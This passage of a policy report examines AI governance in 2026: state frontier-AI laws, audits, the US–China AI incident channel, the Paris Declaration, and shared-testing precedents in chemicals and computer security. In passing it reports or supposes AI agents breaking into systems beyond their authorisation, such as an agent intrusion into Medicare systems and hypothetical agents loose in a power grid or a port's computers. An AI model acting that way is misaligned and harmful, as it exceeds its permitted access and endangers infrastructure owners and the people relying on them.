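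The executive order's phrase "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" therefore describes the frontier laws poorly, though it fits state AI law as a whole better. But states that copy one another also run fewer of the policy experiments they use to justify their independence. New York did not define a reportable incident differently from California, so comparing the two states would not reveal a mistake in California's definition.

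### California's offer to accept a federal rule

SB 53 gives the federal government a way to take over California's role in critical safety incident reporting without preempting state law. According to the copy of the law at Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose requirements for reporting these incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

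A developer can then tell the office that it intends to follow the federal document instead. California treats the developer as complying with the state's own reporting rules as long as it follows that document, and failing to follow it violates California law. The developer can withdraw its declaration at any time, and the office must cancel the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

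This offer is generous in two ways. First, the federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California, so the state could stop learning about incidents that developers must now report to it. The yearly summary of reviewed incidents that the office must publish from 2027 would then have gaps. Second, a guidance document is enough, so the federal government wouldn't need an act of Congress. An agency such as NIST could write voluntary guidance on incident reports, and California would make it binding on every developer that chose to follow it.

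The offer covers only incident reports. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. Every three months, they must send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A federal reporting rule would not release them from either duty.

California does not appear to have used the clause by December 2026, and there was little it could have designated. The FCC proceeding might eventually produce a suitable rule. But the executive order calls for a standard that preempts conflicting state laws as part of a "minimally burdensome" policy, while California will accept only a standard at least as strict as its own. If the FCC wrote a weaker one, California could not use the clause, and the two sides would be back in court over preemption.

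### Whether one audit could serve everyone

The states have not yet agreed on who should check what developers tell them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims, and concludes that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluation. Governments and companies have come up with several ways of bringing in outsiders:

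| Arrangement | What it provides | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audits of a developer's safety practices by an independent third party, from 2028 | A legal duty |
| California, SB 813 (2025 text) | Private organisations, approved by the state, that certify AI models | Voluntary, with some protection in lawsuits for developers that take part |
| California, AB 1405 (2025 text) | A public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct | Rules for auditors, with no duty on developers to hire one |
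| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor | Voluntary |

Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that legally requires such an audit, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The accord has wider reach in one sense, because Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A company that ignores the auditor does not break the law, though it does break a promise to the president, who could retaliate in many ways.

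AB 1405 doesn't compete with the others. A developer in any state could use its register to see which auditors have signed up and who has complained about them, and Illinois could use California's list too. The other three overlap more awkwardly. One firm might spend two months at a developer, reading its safety framework, interviewing staff and checking whether they ran the promised tests before a release. The firm could use the same evidence to tell Illinois whether the developer's practices meet the state's requirements, to tell the developer's board whether its internal controls work, and to help a certifier decide whether a particular model is safe enough.

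Evidence that a developer's controls work does not show that its model is safe, because the developer may be perfectly following a weak safety plan. The two assessments also differ in timing. A yearly audit can judge a company's habits, but Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, so a certificate for one model would soon have been largely out of date.

One audit visit could therefore satisfy all these arrangements, but as they stand it would have to produce more than one report. Before they could accept a single report, the authorities would have to agree on what makes an auditor independent, what evidence the auditor must see and how to write up the findings. Accountants have such standards for company finances, but there is no accepted equivalent for frontier AI, and the first Illinois audits are due in about a year. If Illinois writes detailed instructions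 before then, other states may copy them, as New York copied California. If it leaves the details to developers and their auditors, the audits may be hard to compare even within Illinois.

The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the three state laws as letting developers meet key duties through equivalent or stricter federal standards, so the accord might become a way to meet those duties. The auditor would have to check at least as much as Illinois requires, and the federal government would have to turn a private promise into a standard that a state can hold companies to. An administration that wants minimal burdens has little reason to do this, though a company that has to pay for the Illinois audit anyway has good reason to ask for it.

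### Shared tools and the right to regulate

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general wrote to Congress asking for mandatory safety testing, performance standards and uniform incident reporting. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that they also urged Congress in the letter to prohibit preemption and to let state officials enforce both federal and state protections. The attorneys general therefore appear willing to share federal infrastructure, but not to give up the right to go further than federal rules.

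The federal side also wants a single reporting standard. Matt Schruers, the CCIA chief executive who represented industry at the December debate, said he wanted rules that companies can follow in all 50 states, not preemption "for its own sake." A common form for incident reports, one place to send them, common test methods and common rules for auditors would achieve much of this without requiring any state to give up its power to legislate. The dispute over these measures is a coordination failure, since both sides would be better off with shared versions and California law already sets the terms on which the state would accept one.

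The disagreement over who may regulate is a conflict of interests. Developers can never be sure they have met every requirement if states can add to a federal law, but if states can't, Californians depend on a federal government that may not want to protect them from a particular harm. No technical standard or better form can settle this. The Colorado case has even less to do with infrastructure, because the two sides disagreed about whether preventing discrimination is a proper aim for an AI law.

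Bargaining over preemption gives both its supporters and the states a reason to hold back shared tools they want until the question is settled, which could take years with the present balance in Washington. The cost of overlapping state duties is one of the best arguments for preemption, and a federal reporting rule that California accepted would weaken it. The states may fear that once everything runs through a federal agency, Congress will find it easier to abolish what is left of their role.

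Floor preemption would let the two sides build the shared part first, if state additions used the federal definitions. A developer could then keep one set of records and look up the shortest deadline. If each state also redefined "incident" or "frontier model", as Schruers fears, companies would face almost as much duplication as they do now. The three existing laws give some reason for optimism, because the states used a common vocabulary even though no federal law required it.

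## Two leaders' agreements of autumn 2026: the US–China incident channel and the Paris Declaration

In September 2026, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Six weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine AI companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, a much broader text that neither the United States nor China signed. The channel should be easier to set up because it has only two parties and one purpose, but as of early December, neither government appears to have explained publicly how it would work.

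### What Trump and Xi agreed

Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the two sides kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

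Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on 25 September, and each government published an account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American version, the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would meet again by November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to replace it.

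The two leaders differed more over the purpose of the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always remain under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. China also didn't want the dialogue to replace wider negotiations. Its foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

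In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the first public sign that the talks might cover testing.

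Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks. The next day Bessent announced a further result on American television, an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should start without one. Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding in 2024, but only about nuclear weapons.

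It is unclear how much China agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the military understanding, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

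The next AI dialogue was due in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese daily UDN, gave the date as the 27th, but neither government seems to have published an account of such a meeting. They may have postponed it or kept it quiet. By contrast, a new farm trade working group met on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry described the talks the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

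### What nobody has defined

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent thinks either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu is quoted asking whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

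It is unclear whether the words "its own models" cover models whose weights have been published. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a criminal in a third country could download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital. American officials would probably want a warning if China learned of this. China could reply that the model was no longer under its control and that it had no duty to report the attack. The legal definitions in Europe and California would not help much, because they set out what a developer must report, not what one government must report to another.

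The incident channel's usefulness also depends on who answers it. Two economic officials, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, lead the dialogue. The Treasury doesn't test AI models, and a message about an AI agent loose in a power grid would have to reach engineers at the grid's operator within hours. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email took nine days to get from a public inbox to the Australian prime minister's office, even though the parties were friendly. A Chinese official who received such a warning would also have to decide whether to believe it.

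An American alert would start with a company. Suppose a Californian developer's agent breaks into a Chinese port's computers during training. The developer has to notice, then decide to tell the US government, which the law might not require. American officials then have to judge whether the event is serious enough and whether a warning would reveal something secret before anyone can use the channel. Trump and Xi have agreed on that last step, but the earlier steps on the American side depend on the same patchy reporting duties that left Australia without a warning.

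### Why rivals want warnings but not shared tests

The case for a warning line rests on what Stein would have called a dilemma of common aversions, in which both countries want to avoid the same danger. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A country that mistook an accident for an attack might retaliate, leaving both worse off.

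But an attacker would also claim that an incident was an accident, so a warning is useful only if accidents produce warnings more often than attacks do. A warning sent before the victim discovers the intrusion is better evidence of an accident, because a government whose company has lost control of an agent gains from speaking first, while one that has secretly broken into a network has strong reason to keep quiet until then.

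An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose China discovers an American AI agent in an important network and initially thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. Suppose also that the United States would warn China before the discovery in 60% of accidents and, as a bluff, in 5% of attacks. If China had received a warning, its estimate of the chance of an attack would fall from 50% to about 8%. If the United States explained itself only after China complained, it would claim an accident in either case, so China's estimate would stay at 50%.

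If no warning comes first, the chance that an incident was an attack rises to about 70%, because China would have expected to hear about most accidents. A channel that both sides trust therefore makes silence more dangerous, to a degree that depends on monitoring inside the companies. If they noticed only one accident in ten early enough to warn anyone, silence would raise the chance to 51%, and China would learn almost nothing from it. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find and document the Medicare break-in.

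Shared testing offers much less to two rivals. A warning contains only what the sender chooses to include, but a joint test of an unreleased model would show the other side what the model can do and where its safeguards are weak. Each government could use knowledge of those weaknesses against the other. The United States was reluctant in September to let even British testers see new models before its own officials had reviewed them, so it is very unlikely to invite Chinese testers.

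American officials also think they are ahead and want to stay there. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent calls the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's own department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent is therefore responsible for talking to China about AI risks while also helping to limit the computing power China can use for AI.

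Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks, though a "grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI remains very unlikely. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones would make a warning line both more necessary and harder for an American president to defend.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent mentioned would go further than warnings but not as far as joint tests. The two countries would give up little by exchanging methods that are already public, as the American guidance on benchmarks is. The exchange could still be useful, because comparing methods would help officials understand each other's alerts. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would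 be a larger step, since Trump opposes most such duties at home.

### The record of the military hotline

The United States and China already have a crisis line between their defence ministries, and its history gives little reason for confidence. They agreed to set it up in 2008. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, American officials had spent hours trying to get a senior Chinese official to take their calls.

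The line did not solve this problem. In August 2022 China cancelled talks between senior commanders and two other series of military meetings because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. The two countries agreed to resume high-level military contacts only in November 2023. At the September 2026 summit they promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, so both evidently think these still need improvement.

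A common explanation for the hotlines' failures, which were never due to equipment, is that Chinese leaders treat military contact as a sign of good relations that they can withdraw in protest, and that they suspect a reliable hotline would encourage the Americans to take more risks near China's coast. Chinese officers may also be unable to say anything useful until the political leadership has settled on a position. If either explanation is right, an AI channel would fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

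There are two reasons to hope for better. A hotline call needs someone willing to answer, but an alert about a runaway agent can be a written message with technical details, which the recipient can act on without replying, even when relations are bad. AI accidents will also probably be more frequent and less political than aircraft collisions, which would give officials practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine test messages and reports of minor incidents would be an easy way to form one.

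Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade talks is a gamble, because a serious trade dispute could now shut down the AI channel too. But economic officials meet often and have something to bargain with, so they are less likely than generals to stop answering. China's ministries objected to the chip rules of 16 November, and Xi still received Trump three days later. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 and expects the two presidents to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

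### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris Declaration covers most of what the American and Chinese leaders left out. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, and many of the roughly 50 participants joined by video. The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text, with a list of signatories, as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

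The text has three parts, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. The verbs vary a good deal in strength:

| Subject | What the signatories wrote | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | They are "committed to establishing" it, building on existing frameworks | Who writes it, by when, and whether anyone must use it |
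| Public repository of findings | They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create the repository | Who hosts and pays for it, and who decides what is sensitive |
| Independent testing | Developers commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | When it is appropriate |
| Shutting models down | Developers commit to mechanisms that also work during training and internal use | Whether anyone outside the company checks them |
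| Classifying incidents | They "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications | Whether they will do it |
| A mechanism for cooperating on incidents | They recognise the value of exploring whether one would help | Whether to have one, and its scope |
| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels | When the channels will open |

The repository is the firmest promise about shared infrastructure. If governments and companies published results in one format, a small country could look up what others had found without testing the model itself, and researchers could see where two testers disagreed. The repository would also require the signatories to agree on a report template, which the AI institutes' network has discussed but not settled. The signatories say that network can help make methods and results comparable.

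Most of the signatory governments would have little to put in the repository. Only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are members of the network in their own right, and of these only Britain is known to test unreleased frontier models regularly. Britain's most important findings, such as how a model broke into a simulated company network, are often the ones it has most reason to withhold. Unless someone decides what counts as non-sensitive, a company can also publish the tests its model passed and withhold the rest without breaking its commitment.

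The second part contains what looks like the strictest sentence, a commitment to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise. This requires nothing new in a country that has no such standards for frontier models. The signatory governments also recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but they don't propose a rule.

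The Paris Declaration is weaker on incidents than its introduction suggests. The signatories first call "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting urgent, and in the third part they say they are committed to information sharing and early warning. In the details, however, they only see value in aligning classifications and finding out whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The most likely reason is that the EU members among them already have European reporting rules, Japan and Britain have different rules or none, and the companies don't want to promise a third set of reports before they know what it contains.

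### Who signed, and whether it has teeth

News reports and the official list differ on who signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's official list also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc counts ten by including Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The official list is more authoritative, though it may not be final.

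Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Three EU member states, France, Finland and the Netherlands, signed, but the EU itself did not. Its absence is a serious gap in any common framework because the Commission can legally demand access to models and the AI Act already has its own rules on evaluation and serious incidents. The three countries can't change those powers or rules by signing a declaration.

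CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, such as how much a model may be able to help someone build biological weapons and still be released. Two governments could follow the common framework, give a model the same score, and still disagree about whether it should be on sale. The AI institutes have the same problem, but heads of government were better placed to solve it, because officials who write test methods have no authority to decide how much risk a country should accept.

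Signatories also face no penalty for doing nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to support outside testing only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If the US government again asked them to keep a new model from British testers until the US review was over, they could probably comply without breaking the declaration.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with voluntary promises. A binding treaty would take years to negotiate and ratify, and strict limits would have kept some companies away. Promises can also become law later. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and in 2025 California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Legislators find it easier to require what leading companies already claim to do, and the companies have less reason to oppose the requirement.

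This argument depends on someone turning the promise into something others can check. The repository is the obvious test, because it needs no treaty, no access to unreleased models and very little money. If the signatories haven't opened one within a year or so, CeSIA's complaint will look justified. That would be harder to excuse than the slow progress on incidents, where they promised only to explore.

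### Why Britain signed this time

In February 2025 Macron had hosted a much larger AI summit in Paris. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address the harder questions about national security. The American government published no detailed explanation. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, objected to foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies, and warned against working with authoritarian regimes.

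The 2026 text largely meets the British complaint. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and it describes practical work in which UK AISI already takes part. Britain signed it, which is fairly good evidence that it refused in 2025 because of the terms, as it had said. However, by November 2026 Britain also had a new reason to want American developers on record as supporting outside tests.

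The United States did not sign, even though it was offered a text much closer to its own "AI Security" agenda and China was not a signatory. American officials may object to parts of the text, such as the passages on liability and on standards set by national authorities, but more probably they object to its form as a group agreement. VOA quotes Trump as declaring that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and he has been more willing to deal with one rival leader than with a group whose members might cite the agreement against American companies. China's absence is harder to interpret. It fits Beijing's preference for the UN, but China may not have been invited.

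### A narrow deal between rivals and a broad one among partners

The two agreements have almost opposite gaps. The incident channel connects the governments of the two countries that develop most frontier models, but it has no public definition of an incident, and its only link to testing is a possible exchange of practices. The Paris signatories want common tests, a public record and aligned definitions, but they do not include the US government, which can order Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold a model.

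Two parties can also adjust a private arrangement quickly. If the first American alert proves useless because it lacks the time and address of the intrusion, Bessent and He can agree on a better form at their next meeting. But few other governments will learn anything from these alerts. Nine governments and nine companies will need longer to agree, but what they agree on will be open to countries that did not take part.

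The two agreements could share definitions. If the Paris signatories produced a short public classification of incidents, the United States and China could use it without joining anything, much as Europe adopted an international glossary of AI terms while writing its own requirements. The two governments might well refuse a list associated with France, but they have not announced one of their own.

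For now, a victim's chances of an early warning depend on its nationality. OpenAI has signed the Paris Declaration, which recognises the value of timely warnings, but if one of its agents broke into a Dutch hospital tomorrow, it would have no common contact to warn because the signatories have not named one. If the agent broke into a Chinese hospital, two senior officials would know whom to call, but OpenAI has not promised to tell either of them.

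## Shared testing and shared databases in other fields

The Paris signatories want a common framework for evaluating AI models, but they did not promise to accept one another's test results. OECD members, most of them wealthy democracies, made that promise for chemical tests in 1981 and still keep it. Computer security has a more mixed record. In 2014, governments that recognise one another's security certificates narrowed the range they would accept, and in April 2025 the list of software flaws that most of the world uses came within hours of losing its funding.

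### Chemical tests that every member accepts

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide on several continents must show regulators on each continent how the pesticide affects people and the environment. Manufacturers put the average cost of the tests at about €21.5 million per pesticide, according to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. If every regulator insisted on its own methods, companies would pay for much of this testing several times and laboratories would use many more animals, mostly to reproduce known results.

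Under the OECD's system for Mutual Acceptance of Data, member countries must accept test data from one another if the laboratory followed an OECD test guideline and the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice. A test guideline explains how to run a particular kind of study, including details such as the number of animals and the choice of doses. The principles cover staff, equipment, records and internal checks, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened. Each country inspects its own laboratories. Slides published by Concawe, a research association of European oil refiners, quote the 1981 decision that imposes this obligation and put the number of test guidelines at about 150.

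The inspections guard against fraud. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had faked results. A foreign regulator who reads only the final report would have little chance of noticing such fraud.

Members have to accept the data but not the conclusions another government draws from them. In 2004 the European Commission refused to approve the weedkiller atrazine, while the United States continued to allow it. A regulator can also ask for tests that others don't require.

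### What the chemicals system saves

In 2019 the OECD estimated that its whole Environment, Health and Safety Programme, of which mutual acceptance is the main part, saves about €309 million a year. The figures behind this estimate, rounded, are:

| Item | Million euros a year |
|---|---|
| New pesticides, no repeat testing | 206.9 |
| Biocides such as disinfectants, no repeat testing | 61.3 |
| New industrial chemicals, less testing | 44.7 |
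| Other savings | 4.9 |
| Cost of the programme | −8.4 |
| **Net saving** | **309.5** |

The OECD surveyed governments and companies in three industries in April 2018. From the companies' answers, it estimated how much of a company's test data a second region would reject if each region had developed its own test methods. The estimates were 35% for pesticides and biocides and 30% for industrial chemicals. Companies launch about 11 new pesticides a year, and testing them all once costs €236.5 million. Each pesticide is sold in 3.5 regions on average. If each region had its own methods, companies would have to repeat 35% of the tests for each of the other 2.5 regions, at a cost of 2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million, or €206.9 million a year.

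This calculation depends heavily on a percentage that nobody can observe, and the companies that supplied it benefit from the system. The OECD considers its assumption conservative because regulators would probably reject more. But even if they rejected only 10% of the data for every kind of chemical, the same method would still give a net saving of roughly €92 million, about eleven times what the programme costs. That cost figure covers the OECD's secretariat and the delegates' time and travel, but not the national inspections that make the data trustworthy.

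The secretariat costs only about €4.5 million a year, but more than half of that comes from outside the OECD's regular budget, so a few governments losing interest could do more damage than the small sum suggests.

### How non-members joined

The OECD opened the system to other countries in 1997. A newcomer first accepts data from existing participants while it sets up its own laboratory inspections. Once the OECD has checked that these inspections work, the others must accept the newcomer's data too. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had completed this process by 2019. The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* reports 38 members and seven non-members in the system.

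Membership mainly benefits a country's laboratories and exporters. When Malaysia joined, its safety data became acceptable in all 40 countries then taking part, according to an article reposted by Nexreg. A Malaysian manufacturer could have its product tested at home and use the results abroad. Malaysia had to meet the same conditions as the other members, but it did not have to adopt another country's policy on which chemicals to allow.

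### Why chemical regulators could agree

The agreement was much easier to reach because governments shared data but made their own decisions, so none had to trust another's judgement about what is safe. The same arrangement could work for AI. France could use British results on how well a model hacks into networks and still set its own limit on which models may be sold.

It also helped that chemical companies had good reason to support mutual acceptance, since they would have to pay for any repeat tests. A government that left the system would be imposing that cost on its own exporters. In AI, governments pay for most of their institutes' tests, and a single run can cost as little as $50. A developer that deals with ten institutes loses staff time and may worry about its secrets, but it doesn't pay anything close to €21.5 million for each one. Developers might push harder for mutual acceptance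 if several jurisdictions made them pay for outside checks, as Illinois will from 2028.

AI testing also has no equivalent of the laboratory inspector. When Singapore's first score on a mathematics benchmark was about six points too low in 2024, the institutes found the cause by reading one another's code. Chemical regulators don't normally need to do this, because an inspector has already checked how the laboratory works. Inspections can't catch every mistake, but they give a regulator in a third country some reason to believe a result without repeating the work. AI institutes could arrange similar inspections before they agree on which tests to use, since good records and careful checking matter for any test.

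### Certificates for secure products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory examines that claim, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, participating governments recognise one another's certificates, so a firewall maker with a German certificate can sell to a Japanese ministry without a second evaluation.

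The arrangement has two kinds of members. Issuing members run a certification body, which other members periodically assess. Accepting members recognise certificates but issue none. The Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025. Accepting membership lets a small country benefit, at low cost, from evaluations that it could not carry out itself. It resembles the first stage of joining the chemicals system, except that an accepting member never has to move on to issuing certificates.

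Manufacturers pay for their own evaluations, and governments pay for their own certification bodies. *IEC 15408*, an encyclopedia-style article on the standard, mentions critics who object that no permanently staffed organisation monitors whether members follow the rules, and that nobody controls how a manufacturer makes the product after certification. Both are serious weaknesses. A manufacturer can choose where to seek a certificate, so it has reason to prefer a lenient laboratory, and every member must then recognise the result.

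The arrangement allows exceptions. For instance, a government may decline to recognise a certificate when the product will protect classified information. Members therefore share evaluations of ordinary commercial products while keeping their most sensitive purchases under national control. AI institutes already make a similar distinction, sharing software and general findings but not their secret tests.

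### Why members recognised less after 2014

The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is more secure. At EAL 2 they mainly test the product and study a basic description of its design. At EAL 4 they also read some of its source code.

Under the first worldwide arrangement, from May 2000, members recognised certificates up to EAL 4. A new arrangement replaced it on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by the German security agency BSI, members now recognise evaluations only up to EAL 2 unless the product was tested against a collaborative protection profile. Such a profile is a detailed set of requirements and tests that manufacturers, laboratories and governments write together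 for one type of product, such as disk encryption.

The members explained their reasons in the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement*. They wanted evaluation results that are "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective", and to make ordinary products more secure without greatly raising prices or delaying sales. The old system made this difficult because manufacturers could write their own security claims, so two firewalls with EAL 4 certificates might have passed quite different evaluations. Thorough evaluations also depend more on the evaluator's judgement, and can take so long that the manufacturer is selling a newer version by the time the certificate arrives.

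The 2014 revision was partly a retreat, because a manufacturer could no longer rely on every member to recognise an EAL 4 certificate. Members gave up recognition mostly where they had least reason to believe that two laboratories would reach the same conclusion, and they could restore it by agreeing on a profile. *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies obtain certificates, describes several years of difficult transition before the 26 governments then taking part settled on this approach. Some European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves under a separate agreement.

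China and Russia both adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but did not join the arrangement for recognising certificates, so a common method was evidently not enough. To join, they would have had to accept American and European certificates for products that protect their own governments' networks. If they became issuing members, the Americans and Europeans would have had to rely on Chinese and Russian evaluators. It is easier to trust a foreign laboratory's rat studies than its assessment of a firewall's security. Six non-members had fully joined the chemicals system by 2019, including India, Brazil and South Africa, but not China.

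### The closest parallel to AI testing

Security certification has more in common with AI testing than chemical safety does. The products it covers change with every update, and attackers invent new methods after the test ends. Experts also disagree about how hard an evaluator should try, which is why the American and British institutes got different scores on a reading test in 2024.

Governments could keep recognising one another's certificates because, for some products, they could write down exactly what the laboratory should do. The AI institutes have not done this yet. The Network's July 2026 document gives general guidance on good testing, while a protection profile contains the requirements for one type of product. A protection profile for AI might specify which planted instructions a customer-service agent must ignore, which tools the agent has during the test, and how a tester decides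 whether it passed.

If the AI institutes recognised only results that two of them could reliably reproduce, they would currently recognise few. They could probably include simple benchmarks with clear right answers, but they would have to leave out most tests of agents, because automated judges and human readers still disagree too often about what happened. Starting this narrowly would be disappointing, but it could avoid a problem the Common Criteria members had. They started with broad recognition and later had to narrow it, which was difficult for companies that had already paid for certificates.

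### One list of software flaws, one payer

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and other secrets on many websites in 2014, is CVE-2014-0160. When a software company, a government and a hospital all use this number, they know they are talking about the same flaw.

The list began in 1999, and the non-profit organisation MITRE runs it with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026), more than 530 organisations, including software companies, research groups and national agencies, can assign numbers in their own areas. About a fifth of them are in Europe. Many organisations share the work, but the money came from a single contract, which few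 users seem to have worried about until 2025.

On Tuesday, 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its federal funding for the CVE list would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The Record found in federal documents that the contract was worth $57.8 million and included an option to extend it to 16 March 2026, which CISA used. The extension kept the list running but delayed the risk of losing funding by only 11 months.

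A CISA official blamed a brief delay in renewing the CVE contract on a broad internal review of contracts and stressed that the service never stopped. ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* attributes the near-collapse to the Trump administration's budget cuts. Both explanations could be true if the review was part of a search for savings. Nobody outside the US government had a say, and most users had about a day to prepare.

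### What Europe and others built

The scare quickly produced alternatives, although they differ in how far they depart from CVE:

- A member of the CVE board announced plans for a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over MITRE's work, according to The Stack.
- Luxembourg's computer emergency team launched GCVE, a decentralised system in which participating organisations can issue numbers without a central body handing them out.
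- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database.
- VulnCheck, a private company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could continue assigning them if the system faltered.

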